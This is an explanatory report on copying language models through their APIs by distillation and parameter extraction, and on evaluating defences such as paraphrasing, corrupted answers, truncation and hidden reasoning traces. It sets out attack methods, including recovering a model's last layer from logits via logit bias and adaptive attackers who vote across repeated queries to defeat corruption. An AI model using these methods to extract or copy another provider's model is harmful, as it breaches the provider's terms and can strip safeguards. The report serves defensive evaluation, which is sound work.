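# Defending language models against distillation and extraction without watermarks

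## How a language model can be copied through its interface

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on very large amounts of text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access. Customers send requests and receive answers through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, the channel one program uses to send requests to another). The data interface covers everything that can pass through that channel in either direction, including text, settings, token probabilities and reasoning, and how much of it can pass.

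Model extraction means copying a model by querying it, and it covers two different activities. In distillation, a customer stores the answers of one model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, on them. In parameter extraction, the copier uses the teacher's outputs to work out some of its actual weights or dimensions.

### From a prompt to an answer

A model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write everything that follows in one line:

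$$P(\text{next token} \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(x))$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $g(x)$ is the hidden state, a list of $h$ numbers that the network's layers compute from the prompt. The matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so multiplying it by the hidden state gives every token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by their sum. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Meta's LLaMA models have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

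The system then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a 500-token answer takes 500 rounds. Many current models write a reasoning trace in the same way before they write the answer.

Customers see only some of these stages. The hidden state stays on the server, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned the full logits. Services do sometimes return some of the token probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) explains how users of Google's Gemini models can request the log probabilities of the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives. In its example, the model must label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. It returns Neutral at -0.0214, Positive at -4.8219 and Negative at -5.6293, which correspond to probabilities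 of about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. Honest customers can use such numbers to decide, for example, which doubtful cases to send to a person.

Providers guard reasoning more closely. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create a model response*, customers can request log probabilities, but the reasoning tokens come encrypted, so a customer's program can pass them back in a later request but can't read them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic show summaries of the reasoning instead. Providers also differ in the settings they accept. DeepSeek's API accepts a prefill, in which the customer writes the opening words of the response and the model continues from there. Anthropic removed that option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

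### Distillation, with one example

Suppose a copier sends the prompt "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?" The teacher returns, "From 14:10 to 16:10 is two hours. From 16:10 to 16:45 is 35 minutes. The journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes." The copier stores the pair. During training, the student receives the prompt and predicts the first token of the teacher's answer, then the second token given the first, and so on. The penalty for each token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. If the student gives "two" a probability of 5%, the penalty is about 3.0, and at 50% it is about 0.7. The training program adjusts the student's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next pair.

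One pair changes almost nothing. With $N$ pairs of prompts $x_i$ and teacher answers $y_i$, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the attacker as looking for the student $M'$ with the smallest total penalty:

$$M' = \arg\min_{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(M(x_i),\, y_i)$$

Nothing in this procedure requires the teacher's weights, or a student of the same design.

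The intermediate steps in the train answer are much of what makes it useful for training a copy. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and bare answers, and about 52 to 55% after training on reasoning text from Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 mini. Some of that last gain probably came from the small model learning to set out a worked answer, since its starting score was close to zero.

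A student model's size is one limit on how much it can learn from its teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with students that started from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, R1 scored 79.8%. The student with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 72.6%, the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens of data, compared with the trillions used to train a leading model from scratch.

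### Three attackers

Whether a defence works depends on whom it has to stop. Libon and colleagues describe an attacker by a query budget (how many requests the attacker can make), a data budget (how many different prompts the attacker has) and an interface profile (which inputs and outputs the provider allows). They set no limit on work done on the attacker's own computers, because the provider can't control it. They separate the two budgets because an attacker can send the same prompt more than once. For example, an attacker with 5,000 good prompts and 20,000 requests can send each prompt four times and keep the best answer.

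An attacker who trains on a model's text outputs needs only ordinary access to it. This attacker wants a student model that scores well on the tasks that matter to them, whether or not it resembles the teacher elsewhere. Good prompts are expensive to produce in bulk, so the attacker may run out of them before reaching the limit on queries. A naive attacker trains on the outputs as received, while an adaptive attacker knows about the defence and filters, repeats or repairs outputs to defeat it.

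An attacker who trains on token probabilities gets more from each request. From the restaurant example, a student trained on text learns only that the answer is "Neutral". A student trained on the probabilities also learns that "Positive" was a little over twice as likely as "Negative". In place of the single-token penalty, the training program uses

$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln p_S(v),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for each token $v$. This was the original meaning of distillation when Google researchers introduced the term in 2015. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that APIs do not expose enough for the technique in its full form. Twenty alternatives per token do allow a partial version, though. The budget is again a number of requests, and success is again the student's score, or how closely its probabilities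 track the teacher's. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on defending logits, argues that earlier defences concentrated on text and left this attacker largely unexamined.

The third attacker wants the weights or dimensions themselves. Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover some of them from logits. A logit vector may have 100,000 entries, but it is $W$ multiplied by a hidden state of $h$ numbers, so it is always a combination of the same $h$ columns. If an attacker collects the logits for many random prompts, each new vector after the first $h$ is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent vectors is $h$. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, this number stopped rising at 2,048, the true size of its hidden state. The attacker can also recover $W$ from the same logits, up to a linear transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

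Since no service returned full logits, the researchers rebuilt them from the few log probabilities that OpenAI returned, using a setting called logit bias that lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. For under $20 they recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For under $200 they found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. The measure of success here is fidelity, which is how close the recovered numbers are to the real ones. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. One layer is not enough to make a working model, and Zhao and colleagues regard complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of parameters.

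If a provider offers neither token probabilities nor logit bias, the second and third attackers lose most of what they rely on, but the attacker who trains on text is unaffected.

Stealing the weights by breaking into a computer system is a separate problem. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, describes the weights of a leading model as a file of probably several terabytes. A thief who copies that file has the complete model and can modify it freely, whereas distillation supplies only part of what is needed to train another one. Protecting the file depends on computer security and trust in staff, and changing the model's outputs does not help protect it.

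### Why providers object, and the reply

The first objection to distillation is financial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation gives competitors powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. It accuses three Chinese companies of drawing over 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models.

Sources disagree about how large the saving is. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be even the primary factor. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, offers a possible reason: a teacher's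 outputs mainly give a student its start, and the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its attempts. Another model's attempts are a poor substitute for its own. A teacher can still help at that stage by grading the student's work, and Anthropic reports that accounts it traced to DeepSeek used Claude in this way.

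Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that distillation cuts the computing power a company needs several-fold. That seems the most defensible figure at present. The advisory's stronger claim rests partly on an impossible chronology, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled by the middle of that year.

The second objection is Anthropic's argument that copies are unlikely to keep the safeguards that make the original refuse, for example, to help develop biological weapons. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained a copy of a medical model on its successful text answers alone. The copy had no training in when to refuse, and it gave unsafe answers where the original had declined. Copiers can add safeguards afterwards, so the argument is strongest against those who do not care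 to. Anthropic's example, as reported in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, which a US government centre rated the most capable model for cyberattacks among those with downloadable weights. That rating is evidence that a publicly available model has dangerous abilities, but it does not show how much of that ability came from distillation.

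One reply to the providers is that distillation is an ordinary training method, which nobody in the dispute denies. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Toner notes that academics routinely distil commercial models for research, which the industry largely accepts as long as they do not build competitors. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. China's government rejects the accusations against its companies.

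A sharper objection is that the providers trained on other people's work without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. Anthropic argues that training on copyrighted works transforms them and "does not prevent the sale of the original works" (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*).

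That argument also shows where the providers think the two cases differ. A distilled competitor is meant to take the original's customers, and its maker has broken terms of service that it accepted when opening an account. Many authors would answer that chatbots take their readers too, and that they never had the chance to offer terms. The charge of hypocrisy therefore has weight, but the competitor's maker has still breached a contract. This matters when choosing a defence against distillation, because some people who train on a model's outputs are doing nothing wrong, and a defence that affects everyone who does so will harm them too.

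### Before, during and after copying

Some defences act before an output leaves the provider. The provider can withhold material, for instance by summarising the model's reasoning or leaving out token probabilities. It can also generate text that is harder to learn from, add noise to the numbers it returns, or apply local differential privacy, which guarantees that one randomised release reveals little about the true value behind it. The provider can use these measures on customers it has no reason to distrust, so honest customers also lose some quality, function, speed or money.

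Monitoring takes place while a copier is collecting the model's outputs. The provider looks for signs of copying in requests and accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts from linked accounts, and blocks the requests or bans the accounts. Most customers notice nothing unless the provider flags them by mistake, but a copier who looks like an ordinary customer gets through. Anthropic said in October 2026 that new safeguards, including account bans and restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning, had cut the reasoning data that copiers harvest by about 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. At this stage, the provider can also cap how much each customer collects, which doesn't require judging who is copying.

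Watermarks help a provider detect a copy after it has been made. The provider plants a hidden statistical pattern in its model's outputs as it generates them, and later looks for that pattern in a suspect's text or in the behaviour of a suspect's model. Finding the pattern can support a ban, a lawsuit or a public accusation, but by then the student model has already been trained on the outputs.

Providers can combine these stages. The American agencies' advisory recommends that companies first detect likely copiers and then subtly alter the responses sent to those accounts. Most honest customers would then receive unaltered answers, but the result depends on how good the detection is.

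## Measuring whether a defence works: shortened, paraphrased and corrupted answers

To test a defence against distillation, researchers collect a teacher's answers, apply the defence to them, train a student on the altered answers, and compare its test scores with those of a student trained on the originals. They also score the altered answers to estimate roughly what honest customers would lose. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) applied this method to the simplest changes a provider can make to text, which are paraphrasing it, putting errors in it and cutting it short.

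### The experiment

The teacher was Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. Jiang switched off its separate reasoning mode, so any working it showed was part of the answer itself. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model half the size that could already follow instructions. The teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 Python programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests, such as summaries and creative writing. Jiang applied every defence to the same stored set of answers.

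Jiang tested nine defence settings. For paraphrasing, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote each answer lightly, substantially or completely, with instructions to keep it correct. For corruption, Jiang picked 5%, 15% or 30% of the prompts at random and had the teacher answer them again with plausible working that led to a wrong result. Two settings cut off every answer, one after 512 tokens and the other after 1,024. The last setting removed the worked solution. For a maths problem, a program searched the finished answer for a marker such as "the answer is", an equals sign or a boxed expression, and returned only the result it found. For code it returned the function body, and for open-ended requests the closing paragraph.

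Jiang then trained a fresh copy of the student on each set and tested it on three benchmarks. MATH-500 has 500 competition maths problems, and HumanEval+ has 164 Python problems, checked by running the student's code. MT-Bench has 80 conversations, which a language model marks from 1 to 10. The marker here was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model the student started from, so the scores may be biased towards a familiar style. The attacker was naive and sent each prompt only once.

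### Two ratios

Jiang measures protection with a ratio called distillation effectiveness. For a benchmark $b$ and a score $S_b$,

$$\mathrm{DE}_b = \frac{S_b(\text{student, defended answers})}{S_b(\text{student, undefended answers})}$$

The name refers to the distillation, not the defence, so a provider wants this number to be low. A value of 1 means that the defence made no difference. Distillation cost measures what customers lose:

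$$\mathrm{DC}_b = 1 - \frac{S_b(\text{teacher, defended})}{S_b(\text{teacher, undefended})}$$

A cost of 0 means the teacher's answers score as well as before, and a cost of 1 means none are right. When Jiang removed the worked solutions, the student scored 31.4 in maths instead of 67.8, an effectiveness of 0.46. The teacher's score fell from 78.4 to 12.6, a cost of 0.84.

The table gives the scores for all nine settings. The teacher's defended scores follow from the costs that Jiang reports.

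| Defence | Student: MATH-500 | Student: HumanEval+ | Student: MT-Bench | Teacher: MATH-500 | Teacher: HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 78.4 | 89.6 |
| Substantial paraphrase | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 78.4 | 89.0 |
| Complete rewrite | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| 5% corrupted | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 75.4 | 98.8 |
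| 15% corrupted | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 68.4 | 97.6 |
| 30% corrupted | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 60.0 | 97.6 |
| Worked solution removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 12.6 | 91.5 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 68.2 | 98.8 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 75.2 | 98.8 |

Only one of the 27 effectiveness values, the one for maths after worked solutions were removed, is below 0.93. Paraphrasing left the student's maths score between 63.4 and 69.4, and the complete rewrite gave the highest score of all. Corrupting 30% of the answers left the maths score at 66.6. No defence had much effect on the student's coding performance.

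Customers fared worse than copiers. Even light paraphrasing broke 15 of the 162 programs that had passed their tests, probably because the paraphraser renamed variables or rearranged logic. Corrupting 30% of the answers lowered the teacher's maths score by 18.4 points and the student's by 1.2. Jiang concludes that an answer useful to a customer is also useful to a copier, so altering the text mostly hurts both or neither.

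### Which differences are larger than chance

A different set of 500 problems would have given slightly different scores. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the undefended student, this comes to 2.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.2 points on HumanEval+. The difference between two scores varies about $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as either score alone, so two students must differ by about 5.8 points on MATH-500 or 6.0 on HumanEval+ for chance to be an unlikely explanation by the usual 95% standard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, does the same calculation for the original HumanEval, which also has 164 problems, and finds that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points.

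Removing the worked solution changed the student's maths score by 36.4 points, far more than chance would explain. No other difference in the student's maths or code scores reaches the threshold. The largest gap on HumanEval+, in either direction, is four problems out of 164. Jiang suggests that corrupted data may have helped the student to code by acting as a kind of regularisation (noise that stops a model from memorising its examples), but a gap of four problems could be due to chance.

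The threshold above is stricter than necessary, because all the students answered the same questions. A paired comparison counts only the questions on which two students differ. Wang found that on many tests the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. On MATH-500 that would lower the threshold to a little over 4 points, and the 4.4-point fall under substantial paraphrasing would just pass it. That is weak evidence of a real effect, because about one of the 18 comparisons in maths and code should pass by chance, and the heavier paraphrase did no harm.

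Training also adds variation, since two students trained on the same data with different random seeds will score differently. Jiang trained each student once. Allouah and colleagues trained theirs three times, and for one defence the three-run average still had a standard error of 2.9 points on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 is drawn.

MT-Bench results are harder to judge because the chance variation depends on how widely the 80 scores vary. If we assume a standard deviation of 2 points, differences below about 0.6 could be due to chance. The student's score fell by 0.57, from 8.20 to 7.63, as corruption rose to 30%. The steady decline over three settings is stronger evidence of a real effect than the size of the drop.

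The experiment gives stronger evidence that these defences hurt customers than that they leave copiers unharmed. The teacher's scores fell by 9 to 12 points in code under paraphrasing, by 18 in maths under 30% corruption and by 10 in maths when answers stopped at 512 tokens. All of these drops exceed sampling error, whereas a drop of 4 or 5 points in the student's score would have been hard to detect.

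### The score before training

A more serious problem than noise is that distillation effectiveness leaves out the student's score before training. Suppose a student scores 65 before training, 70 after training on undefended answers and 65 after training on defended ones. Its effectiveness is 65/70, or 0.93, which makes the defence look useless even though the copier has gained nothing. If the student instead starts at 10 and the other two scores stay the same, effectiveness is still 0.93, but the copier has gained 55 of the 60 points it would have gained from undefended answers.

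A better measure is the share of the gain that the defence removes. Writing $S_0$ for the score before training, $S_U$ for the score after undefended training and $S_D$ for the score after defended training,

$$R = \frac{S_U - S_D}{S_U - S_0}$$

This gives 100% in the first example and about 8% in the second. Values above 100% do not mean extra protection, because if training makes a student worse, the copier can throw it away and keep the model it started with.

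After training on undefended answers, the student's score went from 68.4 to 67.8 on MATH-500, from 94.5 to 91.5 on HumanEval+ and from 8.04 to 8.20 on MT-Bench. Jiang gives the scores before training in an appendix. The student made no measurable gain in maths or code, and gained 0.16 on MT-Bench. The formula would therefore divide by −0.6 for maths and −3.0 for code, which gives meaningless results.

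The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the model's makers, confirms that the student was already strong. It gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 75.5 on MATH, 84.8 on HumanEval and 8.75 on MT-Bench. These scores are not directly comparable with Jiang's, since the makers used their own settings and the full MATH test. The code scores are particularly hard to reconcile. HumanEval+ adds checks to HumanEval's problems, so a model should score no higher on it, but Jiang's figure is almost ten points higher. The two teams must have prompted or marked the model differently. In Jiang's HumanEval+ results, the student scored 94.5 and the teacher 98.8, a gap of only seven problems.

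The experiment therefore cannot show that paraphrasing, corrupting or truncating answers fails to stop distillation in maths and code, because distillation did not succeed there even without these defences. Jiang reasons that a defence that fails against a naive attacker will also fail against a stronger one, but this holds only if the naive attacker would succeed without the defence.

The student was capable of improving. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) raised the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 90.0 on MATH-500 by training it on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, a teacher that writes long reasoning traces. Jiang's student had only 10,000 ordinary answers.

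### What the removal of worked solutions does show

The drop to 31.4 puts the student 37 points below where it started, so training on bare answers damaged a skill it already had. Jiang attributes this to the student learning to skip the intermediate steps. Allouah and colleagues provide better evidence that this defence can prevent a gain, because their small Llama model learned far less arithmetic from bare answers than from worked ones. Jiang notes that a distiller might get round the defence by having the student write its own working and keeping whatever leads to the teacher's answer.

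The loss to customers is probably smaller than 0.84. The teacher solved each problem in full before the program removed the working, so a correct final answer should have stayed correct. The fall from 78.4 to 12.6 suggests that the program often extracted the wrong fragment, such as the text after an equals sign partway through the working, or that the marking program did not recognise a result given without working. If the program extracted the wrong fragments, the student also trained on thousands of garbled answers, which may explain some of its decline.

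Customers who want only a final number could lose very little from a working version of the defence, but those who want to check the answer or learn the method would lose most of the answer's value. An accuracy score does not measure that loss. Commercial providers face a similar choice when they hide or summarise their models' reasoning.

### Wrong answers, rewording and cut-offs

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence on corruption, because its student model did improve. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 reasoning traces with correct final answers raised its average over four maths tests from 56.7 to 66.3. Training it instead on the same number of traces with wrong final answers raised the average to 63.1.

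Jiang's ratio for this result would be 0.95, or hardly any protection, but the corruption removed a third of the student's gain (3.2 of 9.6 points). On MATH-500 alone, it removed only 14% (the student scored 88.6 instead of 89.2, from a start of 84.8). Much of the average loss comes from AIME 2024, where the student solved 9 of 30 problems instead of 12. With so few problems, the true share could be much smaller or larger than a third. The student still kept most of its gain when every example ended in a wrong answer, so a provider that corrupts 30% of its answers should expect less protection.

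A likely reason is that the student learns how to approach a problem, and a trace with a wrong ending still demonstrates that. When Li and colleagues replaced 70% of the digits in the correct traces with random ones, the student's average score fell only to 62.0, though replacing every digit lowered it to 2.7. Shuffling all the reasoning steps while leaving the final solution intact lowered the average to 56.1, slightly below the untrained model. Consistent with this, Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering out bad answers before training, and none brought a significant improvement.

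Neither study used deliberate errors, which could be more harmful than unintentional ones. Jiang's experiment did, but it hardly tested them for code. Corrupting 30% of the code answers should have lowered the teacher's score by about 30%, but the teacher solved only two fewer problems out of 164. Most of the programs meant to be wrong must have worked, so it is not surprising that training on them did little harm to the student's code.

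However, the case against random corruption holds for any student model. A provider that applied it to everyone would give paying customers wrong answers. It might consider corrupting answers only for accounts it already suspects, as the American agencies recommend, but the evidence suggests that random errors would do little to hinder distillation even there.

Jiang's results for paraphrasing are less conclusive than they look because the paraphraser and the student were the same model, so the rewritten answers may have been in a style that was especially easy for the student to learn. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a case in which an attacker paraphrased reasoning that the provider had already rewritten as a defence. The student performed worse because the paraphrasing broke up the layout of the steps. A clumsy paraphraser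 may therefore protect a model better than a good one, but it would also make the answers worse for readers. Even with a good paraphraser, a second model must process every response, and Jiang's ratio does not include that extra processing.

Truncation is a weak defence. A limit of 1,024 tokens barely affected customers but had no detectable effect on the student, while a 512-token limit degraded the service for customers more than it degraded the student. Customers and copiers can also ask the model to continue from where it stopped, so the main effect of truncation may be one extra request.

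### A test procedure

A provider can avoid most of these problems by designing the test differently.

An evaluation should first measure the student's score before and after training on undefended answers. If the score does not rise by several times the standard error, the teacher, student or data should be changed before any defence is tested. When the gain is small, the estimated share of it that a defence removes is very uncertain. With a gain of 20 points on a 500-question test, an estimate of 50% still has a margin of roughly 25 percentage points either way. The training prompts should not include test questions or close variants of them.

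Tests of a defence should include at least one student from a different model family than the teacher. Jiang suspects that copying within the Qwen family is easier for the attacker, because teacher and student resemble each other. There may also be less to copy, since both models learned from similar data. Allouah and colleagues avoided both problems by pairing a Qwen-based teacher with a student from Meta's Llama family.

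The test should be repeated with several amounts of data, because a defence that looks strong at 10,000 examples may only force a copier to collect more. In Guha and colleagues' series of students, scores on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3 with about 17,000 examples to 69.0 with 1.2 million, although the quality of the data also improved. It is useful to report the result as a multiple of the data a copier needs. For example, if 10,000 defended answers improve the student as much as 5,000 undefended ones, the copier must buy twice as many answers for the same result.

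Choosing the attacker is the part of testing a defence that needs the most thought. According to Libon and colleagues, studies of defences that alter a model's outputs have usually assumed a naive attacker. This assumption matters because on GSM8K, a naive student scored 34% when trained on outputs that one defence had optimised to harm a student, but Allouah and colleagues got 52% from the same answers by giving more weight to the useful ones.

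An adaptive attacker should at least discard wrong answers wherever the prompt has a known solution or the code has tests. For other prompts with a definite answer, the attacker can ask several times and keep the most common result. Suppose a provider corrupts each response with 30% probability, independently for every request. If an attacker asks five times, at least two responses will be uncorrupted 97% of the time. Correct answers agree with one another, while deliberately wrong ones tend to differ, so the vote will usually find the right answer whenever the teacher knows it. A provider can prevent this by giving the same corrupted answer whenever a prompt is repeated, so the evaluation should also include an attacker who rewords the prompt.

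*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tests an attacker who asks for four responses to each problem and trains on one, chosen according to the defence. The attacker keeps the longest correct response if the defence shortens reasoning, and the shortest correct response if it makes reasoning repetitive. Some attacks leave the attacker worse off, as paraphrasing did above, so it is best to try several and report the most effective.

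A test should also allow the attacker a realistic number of requests. Libon and colleagues propose allowing as many per prompt as an honest customer would need to get a correct answer from the defended model, so the attacker gets more attempts when the defence degrades the answers more. Under 30% corruption, 60% of the teacher's maths answers were right, which would allow about 1.7 requests per prompt if all problems were equally hard.

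Evaluators should train each student at least three times and publish the standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question and sampling several answers to each question, both of which make small differences easier to detect.

Accuracy alone does not show how a defence affects customers. Allouah and colleagues also recorded how much longer the defended teacher took to answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate from 1 to 5 how easily a reader could check the teacher's reasoning. Over 30 traces, Claude's ratings differed by 0.4 points on average from those of a person who did not know which teacher had written each trace.

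## Deciding how much of the model's reasoning to show

Jiang's program cut the worked solutions out of finished answers, which removed most of the answers' value to customers. When a model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, the provider can instead withhold the trace, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and deliver the answer unchanged.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A reasoning trace can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) gives this as the reason for protecting traces. The answer to a hard maths problem usually presents one clean route to the result, while the trace also includes the approaches the model tried and dropped, and the checks that exposed a mistake.

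A longer trace also gives the student more to learn from, because training corrects it on every token. A trace of 5,000 tokens provides 5,000 small corrections, while the bare answer "2 hours 35 minutes" provides a handful. A language model also does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so a student that learns to answer at once has only a few rounds of calculation to find the result. A student that learns from traces can spend hundreds of rounds on intermediate results and use each one in the next step. This probably explains much of the gap that Allouah and colleagues found between training on bare answers and training on reasoning text.

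The copier benefits further by following distillation with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small models on maths by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination beat both.

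They explain the result with a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Distillation raised this number for large $k$ more than reinforcement learning did, so it gave the student an occasional success on more problems. Reinforcement learning needs those successes, because it has nothing to reward when every attempt fails. A student that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts at a problem. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance rises to 34%. Reinforcement learning can then turn occasional successes into reliable ones. A copier who plans to add reinforcement learning can therefore use rougher traces than one who stops after distillation.

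### Why the answer stays good when the trace is hidden

For a prompt $x$, a reasoning model first writes a trace $r$ and then writes its answer $y$ with both the prompt and the trace in view:

$$r \sim P(r \mid x), \qquad y \sim P(y \mid x, r)$$

A provider that hides the trace $r$ publishes only the answer $y$. The model still does the reasoning, so the answer is as good as it would be with the trace shown. If the provider switched the reasoning off instead, the model would draw its answer from $P(y \mid x)$, and on hard problems that answer would often be worse. Jiang's program, by contrast, deleted part of $y$ itself.

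The copier still receives all of $y$, including any explanation in it. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. The researcher needs every step, as does someone training a model to prove theorems, so leaving steps out would harm both. Hiding the trace avoids most of the harm to the researcher because it removes only material that the model did not write for the reader.

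In long conversations, the model may also need its earlier traces. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. While fixing a bug, it may reject an obvious repair at step 5 for a reason that appears only in its trace. If the trace is gone by step 20, the agent has to work out that reason again or risk trying the bad repair. The provider therefore has to decide where to keep the trace between turns, as well as what to let the customer read.

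### The options and their costs

A full trace is the most useful option for someone debugging an agent. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the developer can look for the mistaken assumption that led to it. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects to hiding traces, arguing that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to work out what an autonomous system did. He accepts that a trace is not a fully reliable account of a model's behaviour, but says it often contains the first sign that something is going wrong, so hiding it lets a faulty process run for longer.

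This is a serious drawback for companies that let agents act on live systems. It matters much less to someone who asks for a translation and can judge the result by reading it. Full traces also put customers at risk because they may contain passwords or access keys. Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries keep such secrets from leaking.

A developer can use a summary to see what the model considered and roughly why it acted, but the summary may omit the detail that matters, and the developer can't check it against the original reasoning. An auditor who has to explain a decision months later has the same problem. Summaries do show a waiting user that the model is making progress. They don't reduce the bill for the reasoning, and Anthropic charges the same even when it returns a reasoning block with no readable text.

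With an encrypted block, the customer's program stores the unreadable trace and sends it back with the next request. The provider's system then decrypts it so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that this spares the provider from storing the trace. The customer has to store it instead, and can't search the stored blocks for private information.

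Returned blocks also take up space in later requests. Anthropic's developer documentation *Preserved thinking* states that customers pay for blocks the model can still use as input. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning in each of ten turns, and every block stays in the conversation, the tenth request carries 18,000 tokens of earlier reasoning, and the ten requests together carry 90,000. A provider can charge less for text it has recently processed, but the customer still pays repeatedly for reasoning it can't read.

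The provider could keep the trace on its own servers and give the customer only a reference number for the conversation. A copier would then have no block to collect or move to another account. But the provider would have to store every trace for as long as its conversation might continue, and some customers can't allow an outside company to keep their data. If the provider deleted a trace, the conversation would also lose its earlier reasoning. For debugging, keeping the trace on the server is no better than sending an encrypted block.

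| Option | Debugging and auditing | Tokens and speed | What a copier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Every step is readable, including any secrets | No added cost | The exact trace |
| Summary | The main steps are readable, with no way to check them | Same charge for reasoning; some work to write the summary | The main steps |
| Encrypted block held by the customer | No readable reasoning, and no way to search for private data | Extra data to store and return; repeated reasoning if a block is lost | A block that is useless unless the copier finds a way to expose its contents |
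| Storage on the provider's servers | No readable reasoning | Less to send; repeated reasoning if the record is lost | No trace and no block |

A provider can show customers a summary of the model's reasoning and keep the full version either in an encrypted block or on its servers. Customers can recover some of the missing information by logging the agent's tool calls, which show what the agent did but not always why.

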